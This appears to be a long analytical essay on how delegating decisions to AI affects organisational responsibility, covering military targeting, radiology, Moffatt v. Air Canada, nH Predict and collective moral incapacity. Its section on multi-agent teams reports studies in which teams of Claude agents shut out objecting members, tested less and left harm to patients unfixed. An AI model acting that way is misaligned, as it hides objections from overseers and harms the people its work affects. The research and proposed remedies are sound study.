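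The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. Forty-five seconds may be enough for a tank in an empty desert. But 20 seconds is too short to properly review a strike on a man in a block of flats, because the reviewer has to ask how old the information is, who else lives there, whether the man will later be somewhere more isolated, and whether killing him is worth the harm to the neighbours.

The software did not force the military to rush through 37,000 names. Reviewing each name for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, roughly three working weeks for 50 analysts. If the military could not spare them, it could have shortened the list. This supports the central claim of Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that an accountability gap created by AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in the technology.

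Commanders can also make some judgments before a mission. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) distinguishes selecting a target before a mission from selecting one during it. A commander who programs drones to attack every enemy fighter in a given area has chosen a category in advance, but the machine determines who falls within it. Filler argues that in fast operations, commanders should exercise control at this earlier stage. They test the system, limit where and when it may act, and answer for what it does within those limits. That seems reasonable for warships on the open sea, but in a city the number of civilians near a target changes by the hour, so a proportionality judgment made in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

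### Better estimates and better records

AI could plausibly help armed forces fulfil their duties. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, none of which affects software. Estimates of civilian harm are often crude, and AI could improve them. Suppose officers plan to strike a command post on the ground floor of an office building. A system that combines phone signals, electricity use and past video might show that 40 people are inside at noon and four at midnight. The officers would then have a reason to wait until midnight, which they would not have if they knew only that the building was occupied.

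Filler argues that refusing such help can itself be wrong. Suppose a commander passes over an AI system that is more precise and tightly constrained but less proven, for a slower or less discriminating human process that is more predictable. In Filler's view, that commander accepts avoidable harm to feel morally safe. In the collection of policy briefs that Erskine edited, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks sensibly argues that states should replace people with machines only if the machines are more accurate.

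A better casualty estimate does not settle whether an attack is proportionate. If the midnight strike would kill four cleaners, the officers still have to decide whether the command post is worth their lives. Filler gives the example of a religious site, where an algorithm may calculate the physical damage but cannot evaluate the cultural, political or spiritual harm. A language model could describe those harms, perhaps better than a tired officer, but somebody must still decide how much they count and take responsibility for the decision. An army that adopts a supplier's weighting without discussing it does badly on the test of whether its judgments are its own.

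AI can also leave better records than people do, because a log can show which information a system used and which options it rejected. Filler calls this *traceability* and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the result. A log provides evidence, but somebody must still use it to hold a commander to account.

An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, objects that the evidence does not exist when a targeting system is opaque. The laws of war assume that whoever orders an attack can state the facts that made the target legitimate, and an officer who has only a score cannot do so. This is a strong objection to systems that give only a score, as the Dutch tax authority's model did, but not to those that show the officer the intercepted call and the photograph behind a suggestion. Filler accepts that commanders must not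 use a system, however advanced, in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave.

Filler's model for responsibility is the captain of a US Navy ship, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because her job included building a crew that could sail safely without her. The rule gives captains good reason to train their crews. In Pettit's terms, however, it mainly shows that the captain is accountable. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done. A military could dismiss an officer after every wrongful strike and still keep the staffing levels that left the reviewers 20 seconds. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, argues that the organisation itself must give commanders the training, time and authority to evaluate a recommendation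 critically, and must review strikes afterwards to learn from failures.

### Deciding to go to war

AI could take a state into war without anyone deciding that it should. Erskine and Miller describe how an automated response to a cyberattack, or an encounter between two unmanned submarines, might start an armed conflict faster than people could intervene. In a scenario by Deeks, part of the problem is that an underwater vehicle cannot tell that a shot was only meant as a warning.

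Governments broadly agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed this in November 2024. The agreement leaves open how much those people rely on AI. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which cooperate badly. If each used its own AI system, a president might receive several conflicting assessments within minutes. Most uses of AI in decisions about war will probably be advisory.

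Erskine sees two dangers in such advice. The *risk of misplaced responsibility* is that leaders come to feel that a system has taken over, or at least shares, their responsibility for a war. A prime minister who orders a strike because "the model said they were about to attack" is treating the model as an adviser who can share the blame, which it cannot do. The *risk of predicted permissibility* is that a forecast gives unwarranted certainty to a judgment about several possible futures. States often justify striking first by saying that an attack was imminent, and a single high number can make that seem established. In both cases, going to war looks more permissible than it is.

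The second risk could arise even with a good system. For example, a system might give a warning in 90% of the crises that lead to an attack, and a false alarm in 10% of those that do not. If one crisis in 20 leads to an attack, then 200 crises include ten attacks, and the system warns of nine of them. It also gives 19 false alarms in the other 190 crises, so only nine of its 28 warnings, or 32%, are right. A minister who hears that the system is "90% accurate" may well think that a warning makes an attack 90% likely. But when the system gives no warning, the chance of an attack falls from 5% to about 0.6%, which is a good reason to keep negotiating.

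### What Raven Sentry could and could not show

Between 2019 and 2021, intelligence officers from an American special forces unit and contractors from Silicon Valley built Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. They trained neural networks to find links between past violence and public sources such as weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. *The Economist* reported that the system was about 70% accurate in predicting when and where attacks would occur and how many people they would kill. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who wrote about the project, judged that it did roughly as well as human analysts but much faster. The project ended when American forces withdrew.

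The experiment shows that machine learning can give useful warnings in a war already under way. The system could learn from thousands of earlier attacks in Afghanistan, and officers could usually see within days whether a forecast had come true. Wars between states are much rarer. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) note in *Integrators at War* that each decision to start one typically involves a new enemy, and that past cases may not fit it. They add that nobody can prove afterwards that advice to start a war was wrong. If a state strikes first because a system predicted an invasion, and none comes, the government can say that the strike prevented it.

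Rhombus Power, the consultancy that wants governments to reorganise around AI, says it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. Even if it did, we can learn little from one success about how often its models predict invasions that never happen.

### Renic's case against relying on forecasts

Renic tests AI against two principles that seem to suit it well, because both require estimating a probability. The first is that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. The second is that it should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate into open war. He concedes that people have a dismal record on both. Leaders regularly overestimate their chances and fight out of revenge, fear or frustration. In 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine's resistance to collapse quickly. A system that processed more data and felt no anger might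 have done better.

Renic still thinks the optimism is misplaced. Forecasters can count tanks and money, but morale, will and luck also decide wars, and he doubts that anyone can put a percentage on them. This part of the argument is not decisive, because the experts who misjudged Ukraine were human, and a forecaster could be right more often than they were without measuring morale precisely. Researchers could partly test whether AI would be right more often by having it forecast past crises, although they would need to take care with models trained on accounts of how those crises ended.

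Renic's better argument is that success can mean different things. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Renic imagines that a sufficiently advanced system had advised the NATO states that intervened in Libya in 2011. It would have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but that forecast would not have covered the country's political collapse afterwards. In the Vietnam War, American leaders had plenty of statistics and measured progress by the number of enemy dead, but they neglected the country's history and their opponents' resolve, which more accurate body counts would not have corrected.

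Renic also worries about *action bias*, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Football goalkeepers, for example, tend to dive for penalties when standing still might work as well. An AI system that keeps proposing strikes could strengthen this bias. Always including waiting among the options, and showing its possible consequences, could weaken it. Renic mainly recommends keeping some slack in the process so that leaders have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations that the system was not built to handle. This is good advice for most decisions about war, but a country with missiles already heading towards it will have little time for such deliberation.

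Two other contributors to Erskine's project, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, think AI could make leaders more restrained. In a crisis, each side tends to read the other's defensive moves as preparations for attack. A system could search past and present data for signs that an adversary is acting out of fear, and show leaders how their own moves might look from the other side. Wheeler and Holmes apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed the Soviet Union. These are thought experiments, so they don't show how real leaders would respond. But they describe a use of AI that a government could request as easily as a list of targets, and that would help a state treat war as a last resort.

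If either kind of advice becomes routine, a state may also lose some of its ability to learn from its wars. Erskine and Davis fear this kind of institutional atrophy.

### The people between developers and users

Müller and colleagues use the term *integrators* for the people needed to turn a general-purpose model into a tool that a ministry or headquarters can use. Integrators explain to developers what officers need, explain to officers what the system can and cannot do, and fit the system into existing procedures. Others hardly notice this work until it fails, and then they tend to blame either the designers or the users.

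A sound technology can fail when it is poorly integrated with the people who use it. In 1942, Japanese forces kept reusing the same codewords for places, which weakened their cipher however good its mathematics was. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" stood for Midway, an island in the Pacific. They had Midway broadcast a false message about a water shortage, and soon afterwards read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Japan lost the battle that followed. Müller and colleagues think that better integration, especially better user training, would have made the procedure safer.

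They expect integrators of AI to have a harder job. The users of a cipher know what they want from it, but a cabinet may want only "the right advice". Senior users often know little about the technology, and developers often know little about war. A system for heads of government also has so few users that ordinary testing hardly works. Integrators also have little power. Many are temporary contractors whom a minister or general can overrule or dismiss, so they may keep their doubts to themselves, unlike the captains of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, who put theirs in writing.

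In the American case, Anthropic developed the model, Palantir integrated it and the military used it. The day before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out, and newspapers reported that the military still used Claude in the campaign. A military that has built a model into its procedures cannot quickly do without it, which weakens its ability to correct a bad choice.

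Müller and colleagues list ten "pillars" of responsible integration, from the first discussions of what a system is for, through data and documentation, to plans for shutting it down in an emergency. They also want integrators to have compulsory training, regular discussions with users, and the status of safety-critical staff. That status probably matters most, because an integrator who knows that a model is unreliable in snow can prevent a wrongful attack only if others are required to listen to her.

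### Moral skill among officers

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that even a system that improved every decision might leave officers worse at making them. They draw on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. It differs from technical skill, which applies fixed rules, and people acquire it only by practice. In Aristotle's words, we become "brave by doing brave acts". An officer who accepts a machine's suggestions all day is likewise practising deference, and she may later fail to notice the one target that she ought to refuse. Ringquist and Thompson call this loss *moral deskilling*. They don't oppose using AI, and say that an officer who ignores a tool that would improve her decisions lacks prudence.

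Their argument is plausible but untested. Evidence from colonoscopy is mixed on whether doctors lose skill by using AI, and moral judgment is harder to measure than the number of growths a doctor finds. Officers may also be less credulous than the argument suggests. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and researcher who took part in Erskine's project, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They generally trusted AI, but their trust depended on factors such as non-lethal use, precision and human oversight. However, their survey answers may not predict how they would act at the end of a night shift with 80 targets an hour to approve.

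Staff colleges could test how an AI system's recommendations affect officers' willingness to refuse targets. They could give officers a simulated list of targets that included some doubtful ones, and record how many each officer refused with and without the recommendations. Repeating the exercise after officers had used the system for a year would show whether they were losing the habit of refusing. AI could also generate hundreds of hard cases for officers to practise on without putting lives at risk.

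## AI in companies and other workplaces

Several researchers have spent months or years watching people use AI in hospitals and companies, which is rarely possible with officers approving targets. Their field studies show when staff make a system's output part of their own reasoning and when they only pass it on.

### Radiologists who questioned the tool

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. In 2019 the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching the doctors at work, and recorded over 1,000 cases. Three departments each had their own AI tool, one for detecting lung cancer, one for detecting breast cancer and one for estimating "bone age", the maturity of a child's skeleton. All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published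 tests and gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in on it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans. One doctor found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. The radiologists never learned how the tool worked, but they looked for their own reasons to accept or reject what it had marked, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI. The toymaker's directors would have to do the same to endorse a system's answer instead of just receiving it.

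The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms. The bone-age radiologists had more time per case but only one X-ray to go back to, and they compared it with a textbook that gives one standard picture for each year of age. An answer from the tool such as "11 years 8 months" meant little to them. They looked at the same X-ray again and usually kept their first opinion.

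Time probably explains much of the difference between the three departments. Attitudes do not, since all three welcomed new technology. If checking the tool's marks took two extra minutes per patient, a breast radiologist who sees 100 patients a day would need another three hours and 20 minutes. A hospital that buys AI to save time is unlikely to allow that. Urbanside had also not switched on a feature that could show which parts of the X-ray had influenced the bone-age result. Managers' decisions therefore partly determined whether its doctors could reason with the tools.

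Lebovitz and colleagues argue that keeping a person "in the loop" who doesn't question the AI's results is much closer to automation than to collaboration. This is true of people who accept results unexamined, but it fits the breast radiologists poorly, since they mostly ignored the tool and decided much as they would have without it. Nobody followed the patients long enough to learn whether ignoring it was a mistake.

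### The sales staff who pretended

Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2020), in *Make way for the algorithms*, followed a large telecoms company that introduced algorithms to predict which business customers were likely to buy. Until then, its 100 account managers had relied on knowing their customers personally, through lunches, sporting events and news of their families. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), a summary of the two-year study, the account managers disliked the new method but kept quiet and pretended to use it. The data scientists who had introduced it hid how little anyone used it and declared it a great success. Senior managers believed them, adopted the method in full and eventually made the account managers redundant.

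Pachidi and colleagues say that the company's "regime of knowing" had changed, meaning its shared sense of what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who has the authority to decide. Replacing the old regime may have been justified, since a manager who dines with his customers every month can easily mistake friendship for demand. But the company did so without real evidence that the new regime worked better, because both groups of employees had concealed the evidence. In March's simulation, organisations learn from dissenting beliefs. The account managers held such beliefs but kept them to themselves, so the company could not learn from them.

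An article in Tech Policy Press, based on 50 interviews, describes middle managers who feign success with AI because the job market is weak. It also mentions a survey of white-collar workers in which senior executives rated generative AI as far more effective than the workers did. A board that asks its managers whether AI has improved the company's decisions may therefore get a misleading answer.

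### How assistance turns into automation

Business writers often advise companies to use AI for *augmentation*, where people work closely with a machine, and to avoid *automation*, where the machine takes over the task. In their review essay *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) accept that a company must choose between the two for a given task at a given moment. But they argue that the two are connected over time, because working closely with a machine can teach managers enough about a task to automate it.

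Their example is recruitment at the bank JP Morgan Chase. Experienced personnel managers worked with an AI system for a year to find which facts about candidates predicted good performance there. They removed predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, hoping to make it fairer, more consistent and faster.

During that year the managers did much of the bank's thinking about whom it should hire. If they did it well, the automated system applies their judgment to every candidate, including those whose applications a tired recruiter would have skimmed. However, the bank can revise that judgment only if someone is still responsible for checking whether last year's predictors suit this year's candidates. Raisch and Krakowski note that people and machine influence each other so closely in this process that their contributions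 to the resulting model may become impossible to separate. A rejected candidate who asked whether people or the machine had ruled her out might get no clear answer.

### The chatbot that Air Canada disowned

Customers have gone to court over whose decision it was. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the site said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused.

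In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

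The airline's argument would have created an ethics sink, because a chatbot cannot pay compensation or understand why it should. It would also have allowed the company to disown any statement written by its software. On Pettit's account, this would make the company a much less responsible agent, no matter how many customers it answered. The ruling concerned accountability rather than blame.

### The dispute over nH Predict

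A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth depends on whether software made the coverage decisions at all, whereas in the airline's case nobody disputed that the chatbot had written the message. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued, alleging that the company had used these forecasts to cut off payment, overriding the patients' doctors, and had disciplined employees who departed from the forecasts. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. It said that nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that decisions followed the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

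A management target can turn software's advice into a decision without anyone changing the software. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's forecast, and later within 1%. If that is true, a case manager with a forecast of 20 days at first had about 14 hours of leeway either way, and later less than five. She could still read the patient's file and form an opinion, but she could hardly act on it.

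The complaint also alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed against a refusal won about nine times in ten. That inference is weak because, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. But a company that kept losing nine appeals in ten would have good reason to examine a sample of the refusals that patients didn't appeal.

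In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer's documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the remaining dispute is partly about whether the company kept that promise. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

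### When employees direct and review

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in delegating their work to it. Three of them published figures on this in the autumn of 2026, and each company measured something different.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | Share of its AI research and development that its model Claude led, under human supervision |
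| OpenAI | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | Share of research tasks handed to its agents that they completed unaided, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% | Share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute |

Anthropic published its estimate in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development and based it on ratings by its own models. OpenAI's figures, from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), vary widely by task. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind's figure comes from an October report by the news site Decrypt, which also reported that AI already wrote most of the company's production code. The figures are broadly consistent. AI does much of the work at these companies, and people still decide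 what it works on and check much of what it produces.

A newspaper editor may write nothing herself, yet the paper's judgments are largely hers, because she chooses the subjects, rejects weak articles and sends reporters back with questions. She can do this for 20 articles a day. With 500, she could read little more than the headlines, and her judgment would shape the paper mainly through the instructions she had given at the start.

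Even a careful reviewer can assess only what she is shown. Suppose the toymaker asks an AI agent to halve the number of bears that customers return. The agent considers sewing the eyes on more tightly, which costs money, and rewriting the returns form so that fewer people finish it. It submits a clear, well-tested new form, and a manager checks it for mistakes, finds none and approves it. The agent has framed and weighed the options, while the manager has made the final decision without knowing that the alternative was to make the bears safer, or that the form would discourage parents from returning them. The company's judgment would be better if she had to ask what else the agent had considered, or if the original instruction had mentioned why parents return bears.

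In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) points out that a person often receives the output of several agents that have already planned, debated and checked one another's work. Liu proposes that companies design an "interface organization" between these agents and staff. It would specify which outputs the company may use, what evidence and doubts must accompany them, which records to keep, and where a person must still judge. At the toymaker, it could require every proposal to list the alternatives the agents rejected. Staff would need time to read the list, though, or they would be in the same position as Urbanside's breast radiologists.

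### Teams of agents behave worse than one

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI, and others will consist only of AI agents where agents are faster or cheaper. Companies without people, like Werhane's imagined Robotron, may soon exist. Developers may not be able to make such an organisation behave well just by training each of its agents to behave well.

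Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for advice to a business and drew on real enforcement cases, such as one against a lender that had raised its profits by discriminating among borrowers. The other two asked for software. On average, the teams met the business goals better but complied less with the standards of conduct that the developer had trained the model to follow. For one model, Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. Single agents also refused harmful requests more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded all refusals.

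When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. The agent that wrote the final proposal was then less likely to learn that anyone had objected. People also shut out colleagues who object, but these agents had no careers to protect and no grudges, so the change in who emailed whom was enough to keep an objection from reaching the agent writing the proposal.

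*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens and how to prevent it. In the first task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatment. Keeping to the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

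The second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which false stories attracted more readers. Again the agents could not meet both the goal for avoiding misinformation and the goal for total views. Each team had a project manager that divided up the work and eight programmers that could not talk to one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran about 30 trials of each arrangement with each of five Claude models.

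On the sepsis task, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, about 35 for two other recent models, and five or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the same team did on a different task.

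### Diffusion of responsibility and its remedies

*Diffusion of responsibility* is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it among the agents by having another model read the transcripts. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. An agent that noticed harm might instead say that fixing the program was somebody else's job, argue that it did not need fixing, or say nothing.

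With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to four points. On the news task, the same adjustment removed only about a sixth of the gap, so other factors also contributed. The behaviours were not assigned at random, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the gap.

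Each agent behaved sensibly, since a programmer that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can also cause harm. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its doors open under a similar division of labour, in which everyone could assume that closing them was somebody else's job.

The table gives the gain in safety score, in percentage points, over the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
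|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. Together they were the most reliable remedy, bringing the teams up to the standard of the single agents on the sepsis task, and within a few points of it on the news task for every model but one. The lead seems to have worked by getting somebody to test and repair the program. The document hardly affected testing and probably worked by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

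Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety also failed, and so did requiring programmers to report concerns to the project manager. Having a lead differed from these two arrangements because one agent had both the duty and the power to act on it.

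In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote proposals for ten consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Claude Opus 4.1 again scored lower on ethics in teams than as a single agent. Adding an ethics lead, who was outside the normal chain of command but had authority over the team, raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well worked best. The gaps were smaller for most other models.

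The experiments used only Claude models, and the teams had no human members. A person in the role of safety lead might do better or worse. A higher safety score also does not always mean a better decision, because a program that treated every patient would have earned a perfect score. Even so, the results are good evidence that an organisation's ability to notice moral reasons and act on them is different from the ability of its members. The same model recognised the danger when it worked alone but overlooked it in a team, and changing the team's decision structure largely corrected the problem.

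However, copying human organisations does not always work. Liu calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". They divide work and develop routines as people do, but they have no professional identity or sense of moral responsibility to guide them when the procedure has a gap. The information that passes between them holds them together, and they lose some of it at every handover. If each handover preserved a given warning 90% of the time, the warning would survive three handovers 73% of the time. In Liu's simulations and trials with real models, structures modelled on human teams often did worse when they added such handovers, while agents that worked from a shared record did better. On Liu's account, adding agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed the added burden of passing on information, computing and managing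 risk.

### What a firm can notice with AI

Most companies collect far more information than their staff can read. A toymaker may receive 40,000 complaints a year, with each clerk reading a few thousand. If one complaint in 5,000 is about loose eyes, the fault will look like an isolated accident to every clerk. A language model could read all 40,000 and group the eight complaints about loose eyes, which would give the company a reason to act that no single employee could have given it.

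Urbanside's lung department shows that this can work even among experts. Its tool regularly led doctors to add nodules they had missed, and one radiologist said it sometimes caught things she had looked at and "totally ignored". But such a tool can also misdirect doctors' attention. Bernstein, a researcher, told the medical journal AJMC (2026) that radiologists seem to be more accurate overall with AI, but that when the AI is wrong, it can lead them into errors they would not have made alone.

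The radiology researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol think the usual arrangement, in which a doctor and an AI tool both look at every case, leaves medicine "stuck between distrust and dependence". RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports their proposal to separate the two roles clearly. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, tried something close to this. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest.

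Hernström and colleagues (2025) studied clinics where software scored each image and the score determined how many doctors looked at it. They reported that this procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal one, with 44% fewer readings and hardly more false alarms. The software was newer than Urbanside's, which may explain part of its success. But the clinics had also changed their procedure, and the readings this saved gave radiologists more time for the women most likely to have cancer.

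## Responsibility when an organisation has weakened its own capacities

The Swedish clinics rearranged their work so that doctors had more time for the women who most needed it. An organisation can just as easily rearrange its work so that nobody has time to notice what is going wrong, or the power to stop it. Suppose the rent agency has done this. Its software picks the facts that go into each file, offers only two outcomes and closes most complaints. The agency then refuses rent to several hundred people who were in hospital. If it could no longer see why that was wrong, it may seem to have escaped blame:

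1. An agent deserves blame for an action only if it was able to respond to moral reasons when it acted.
2. An organisation can lose that ability by delegating deliberative steps to AI systems.
3. So an organisation that delegates enough does not deserve blame for what it does afterwards.

Few people will accept the conclusion, because it lets the agency gain an exemption by damaging itself. The problem predates language models. De Haan (2023) calls it self-induced moral incapacity in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, and his examples are reorganisations rather than software. Philosophers defend corporate responsibility largely because it covers wrongs for which no individual is fully to blame. If a company can escape responsibility by disabling its own moral capacity, no one is fully to blame for those wrongs.

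List and Pettit considered groups whose rules keep moral questions off the agenda. They were not very worried, because they thought few groups would adopt such rules and that the law should forbid them. De Haan replies that a company might profit from such a rule, and that not every society will have such a law. AI makes the expected rarity of these rules even less reassuring, because the rent agency can lose its moral capacity as a side effect of saving money on caseworkers, without anyone proposing to ban moral questions.

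### Losing an ability and not using it

The second premise is true of fewer organisations than it seems. De Haan divides a group's moral competence into three general abilities, and a group must have all three to be a moral agent. A group can have a general ability without an opportunity to use it, just as a tennis player miles from the nearest court still knows how to serve.

| Ability | How a reorganisation can remove it | How delegation could remove it at the rent agency |
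|---|---|---|
| Grasping moral reasons | New rules restrict every committee's agenda to other topics. | Managers may discuss only the figures on a dashboard, and hardship is not one of them. |
| Connecting those reasons with the evidence | Staff who see the harm have no way to tell the people who decide. | Software reduces each interview to fixed fields, and none of them can record a hospital stay. |
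| Acting on the result | An intelligence agency sends all moral questions to a unit with no power over its operations. | An ethics team may comment on the software but cannot halt a refusal. |

A bad culture alone does not make an organisation morally incompetent. De Haan imagines an investment firm full of greedy people, where anyone who raises a moral objection risks demotion or dismissal. He argues that the firm is still morally competent because its members are able to object and their colleagues are able to listen. Similarly, a law firm that never settles a case is still able to settle one.

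If caseworkers could read the interview notes and reverse a refusal, but automation bias has led them to stop doing so, the agency still has the ability and gets no exemption. The second premise applies only if the agency has deleted the notes or taken away caseworkers' power to reverse refusals.

A common case falls between these and is harder to classify. Suppose a caseworker has 240 refusals to sign in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each, and reading the notes takes ten. She is free to read any particular set of notes, but even if she did nothing else, she could read only 48 of the 240, or 20%. De Haan holds that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of the cases in which one tries. By that standard, a workload can remove an ability just as a missing button can, and managers who set such a workload have changed the agency's structure, whatever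 they think of its culture.

### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

When an organisation really has lost the ability, the words "when it acted" in the first premise matter. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*, since they trace blame for what an agent did while incapacitated back to a choice it made while still capable.

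De Haan's example is a man who hypnotises himself so that he will rob a bank. During the robbery, still hypnotised, he shoots and kills a teller. Reasoning with him at that moment is pointless, and the police should treat him as a danger to contain. Once he comes round, we rightly blame him for the killing as well as the robbery, though he planned only the robbery.

De Haan concludes that an agent can become responsible for an act later, even if it wasn't responsible at the time. An organisation can always become responsible in this way, he argues, because its members or an outside authority can change its rules, whereas a person who permanently damages his own mind may never do so. If the rent agency brings back interviews and gives caseworkers the power to act on them, we may blame it for the refusals it issued while it lacked this capacity. If it lost the capacity by accident, it may deserve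 less blame, but it is still responsible for the same acts.

Recovering its moral capacity may not be enough to make an organisation responsible for an earlier wrong. Lambrecht points out in *Self-induced Moral Incapacity, Collective Responsibility, and Attributability* that the wrong must still belong to the organisation that has recovered. The changes that restore moral capacity may also replace whatever made the organisation the same agent as before, and it could then argue that an agent that no longer exists committed the wrong. Lambrecht does not claim that this always happens, and notes that philosophers have no developed account of what makes a group the same group over time. A public agency that has kept its predecessor's powers, budget and records would have a weak case for being a different agent, while a company that has sold its factories, changed its trade and replaced its board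 would have a better one.

### When the loss was gradual

Tracing works best when there was one decision with a foreseeable result, as when the driver took his first drink. Organisations often delegate through a series of small decisions instead. Suppose people at the toymaker read all 40,000 complaints a year, and each year a manager lets the software close a fifth of the complaints that people still read. After ten years, people read about 4,300 a year (40,000 × 0.8¹⁰). None of the ten decisions by itself ended the company's ability to notice a dangerous toy, and each manager may have reasonably thought that the remaining checks were enough.

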